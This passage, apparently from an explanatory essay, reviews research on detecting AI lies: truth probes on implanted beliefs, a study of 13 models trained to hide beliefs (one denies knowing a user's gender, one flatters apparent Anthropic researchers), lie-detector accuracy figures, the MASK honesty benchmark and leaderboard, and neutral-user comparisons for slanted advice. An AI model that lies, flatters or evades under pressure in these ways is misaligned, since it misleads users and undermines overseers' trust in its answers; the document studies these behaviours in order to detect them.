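Slocum and colleagues also applied an ordinary truth probe to the model's internal activity. The probe classified most implanted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. This held for facts implanted by prompting as well as by training, even though the model gave up the prompted facts far more easily. The probe may have detected what the model was assuming in that conversation, which need not be a lasting belief.

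The researchers then trained stricter probes on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, specifically to recognise implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. They missed every invented event from after the model's training data ended, and three of the five from before. Even when a probe caught a false fact, the model may still have believed it. One probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

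### Can a lie detector find lies that training taught?

A model trained to say something false might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the words as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found little evidence that earlier test models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A lie detector that failed on those models may have failed because they weren't lying.

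The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed what they then denied. One of these models treats every user as a woman and uses feminine word endings when it translates her sentences into French. If a user asks whether it knows her gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, then tells her it has no information. Another model, whose behavior is closer to sycophancy, gives uncritical praise to anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else.

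On 31 models that were only told to lie, detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on models trained to lie. Detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities typically had a balanced accuracy (0.5 is no better than guessing) of 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when told to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in the reasoning.

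Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers must show what a model believes before they can show that it is lying, and that this already requires a kind of lie detector. Researchers can therefore test new detectors only on lies that somebody can already expose. Some lies may also leave no common trace. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the extreme example of a program that looks up every reply in a huge stored table. It could give deceptive answers, but a probe would find no internal process that distinguished them from honest ones.

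### How MASK separates lying from error

Researchers can test for beliefs without looking inside a model by comparing what it says in different situations. The best-known test of this kind is *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Each example concerns a settled fact, such as whether the American poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The researchers give the model a reason to answer falsely, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Separately, they ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

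| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | Same | Accurate and honest |
| Consistently right | Different | Accurate but lying |
| Consistently wrong | Same | Mistaken but honest |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief, so no lie |

When the benchmark appeared, none of the models shown in the main results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but didn't lie less. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to be honest and truthful, which is close to Herd's order to tell the truth. This raised the honesty scores of two old Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, but they still lied a great deal.

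Later scores are much higher. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, the top score in October 2026 was 96.3 out of 100. It had barely moved since September 2025, when Scale AI's *MASK* page listed a top score of 96.1. These are some of the 2026 leaderboard's entries:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.9 |
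| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 |

All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest assistants of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher when it reasoned first, which fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning tends to make models more honest.

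The score is the share of cases in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief count the same as truthful answers. A model that lies in 40% of cases scores 60 whether it tells the truth or evades in the rest. According to Scale Labs, evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses.

### What MASK takes for granted

MASK assumes that a model has beliefs, that neutral questions reveal them and that pressure doesn't change them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a model without beliefs couldn't lie by their definition. To keep pressure from changing a belief, they left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence. Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probability predicts most of its other answers, which gives these assumptions some indirect support. GPT-4o's own reports also give some support. When Ren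 and colleagues removed the pressure and asked it whether its earlier answer had been honest, its replies matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

MASK doesn't test questions like the founder's, because it excludes subjective or widely debated matters and doesn't measure omissions. In a comment on the LessWrong announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators says that the test marks lies of omission as evasion. An AI that wrote four warm paragraphs about her plan without giving a verdict would therefore improve its honesty score. A high score is good evidence that a model won't readily contradict a plain fact under pressure, but weak evidence that it will give balanced advice.

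### Measuring shading without beliefs

Even if the founder's AI has no beliefs to be insincere about, researchers can still measure how far its answers mislead her.

People can compare an AI's answers with the truth when the truth is known. If an AI is too hopeful about new businesses, this comparison would show it, whether the AI is lying, mistaken or indifferent to the truth.

They can also compare its answer to the founder with its answer to a neutral user, who gives the same facts but doesn't say which answer she wants. If the AI tells the neutral user that the venture has a 30% chance of success and tells the founder 55%, the founder's hopes have raised the estimate by 25 points. This comparison is especially useful for hard-to-check questions because it doesn't require waiting to see whether the venture succeeds.

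Researchers already use a similar rule to identify lies. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the Liars' Bench data set counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. The neutral-user comparison requires neither instructions to deceive nor a right answer. It would also expose the model that praises only Anthropic researchers, and it wouldn't need a probe or access to the model's reasoning.

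One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model's estimate depends partly on the reasoning it happens to write. If its answers to the same question typically vary by 10 points, the difference between two single answers will vary by about 14 points by chance. Averaging the answers from 25 fresh conversations with each kind of user reduces this to about 3 points, so a gap of 25 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

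Prose is harder to compare than numbers, so researchers could give each reply to people who know nothing else about the venture and ask them to estimate its chances of success. If those who read the founder's version say 89% and those who read the neutral version say 67%, the AI has slanted its answer, even if every sentence in both versions is true.

Part of a gap can be legitimate, since the founder's conviction may be slight evidence that she will succeed. Testing two users with opposite hopes, like the founder and her anxious brother, helps show how far the AI follows what the user wants.

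Beliefs matter more to the head of the AI company. She may want to know whether a new system has a hidden aim it hasn't yet acted on, and she can't find that out by comparing the advice it gives different users. Cooney and colleagues describe the kind of assurance she would need, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current lie detectors can't provide it.

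### Should AI be truthful rather than honest?

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that avoids most of the difficulty about beliefs. Under this standard, an AI would be held responsible for a false statement even if it believed the statement. This removes the advantage an AI might gain in training from convincing itself of whatever people like to hear.

No adviser is always right, so the proposal targets "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the AI could feasibly have known this. It suggests that institutions could judge such cases by testing AI systems before release and examining their statements afterwards. For example, if an AI told the founder that most new restaurants last 20 years, an evaluator could look up the figures and find the statement negligent without asking what the AI believed.

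The standard is much harder to apply to a forecast about her own venture. An evaluator who doesn't know the venture's chances can't easily say that 55% was unacceptably likely to be wrong. If evaluators relied on their own opinions, developers would have a reason to train AIs to agree with those opinions, which would recreate the problem of the evaluation simulator. The four warm paragraphs would also meet a standard for individual statements.

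Comparing the AI's answers to the founder and a neutral user could partly fix this weakness. If the same AI tells the neutral user 30% and the founder 55%, it could evidently have told her 30% too. An evaluator could therefore call the 55% negligent without knowing how the venture will turn out or whether the AI believes anything. But an AI that was equally hopeful with everyone would show no gap, and nobody could prove it negligent until enough of the ventures it had encouraged had failed.
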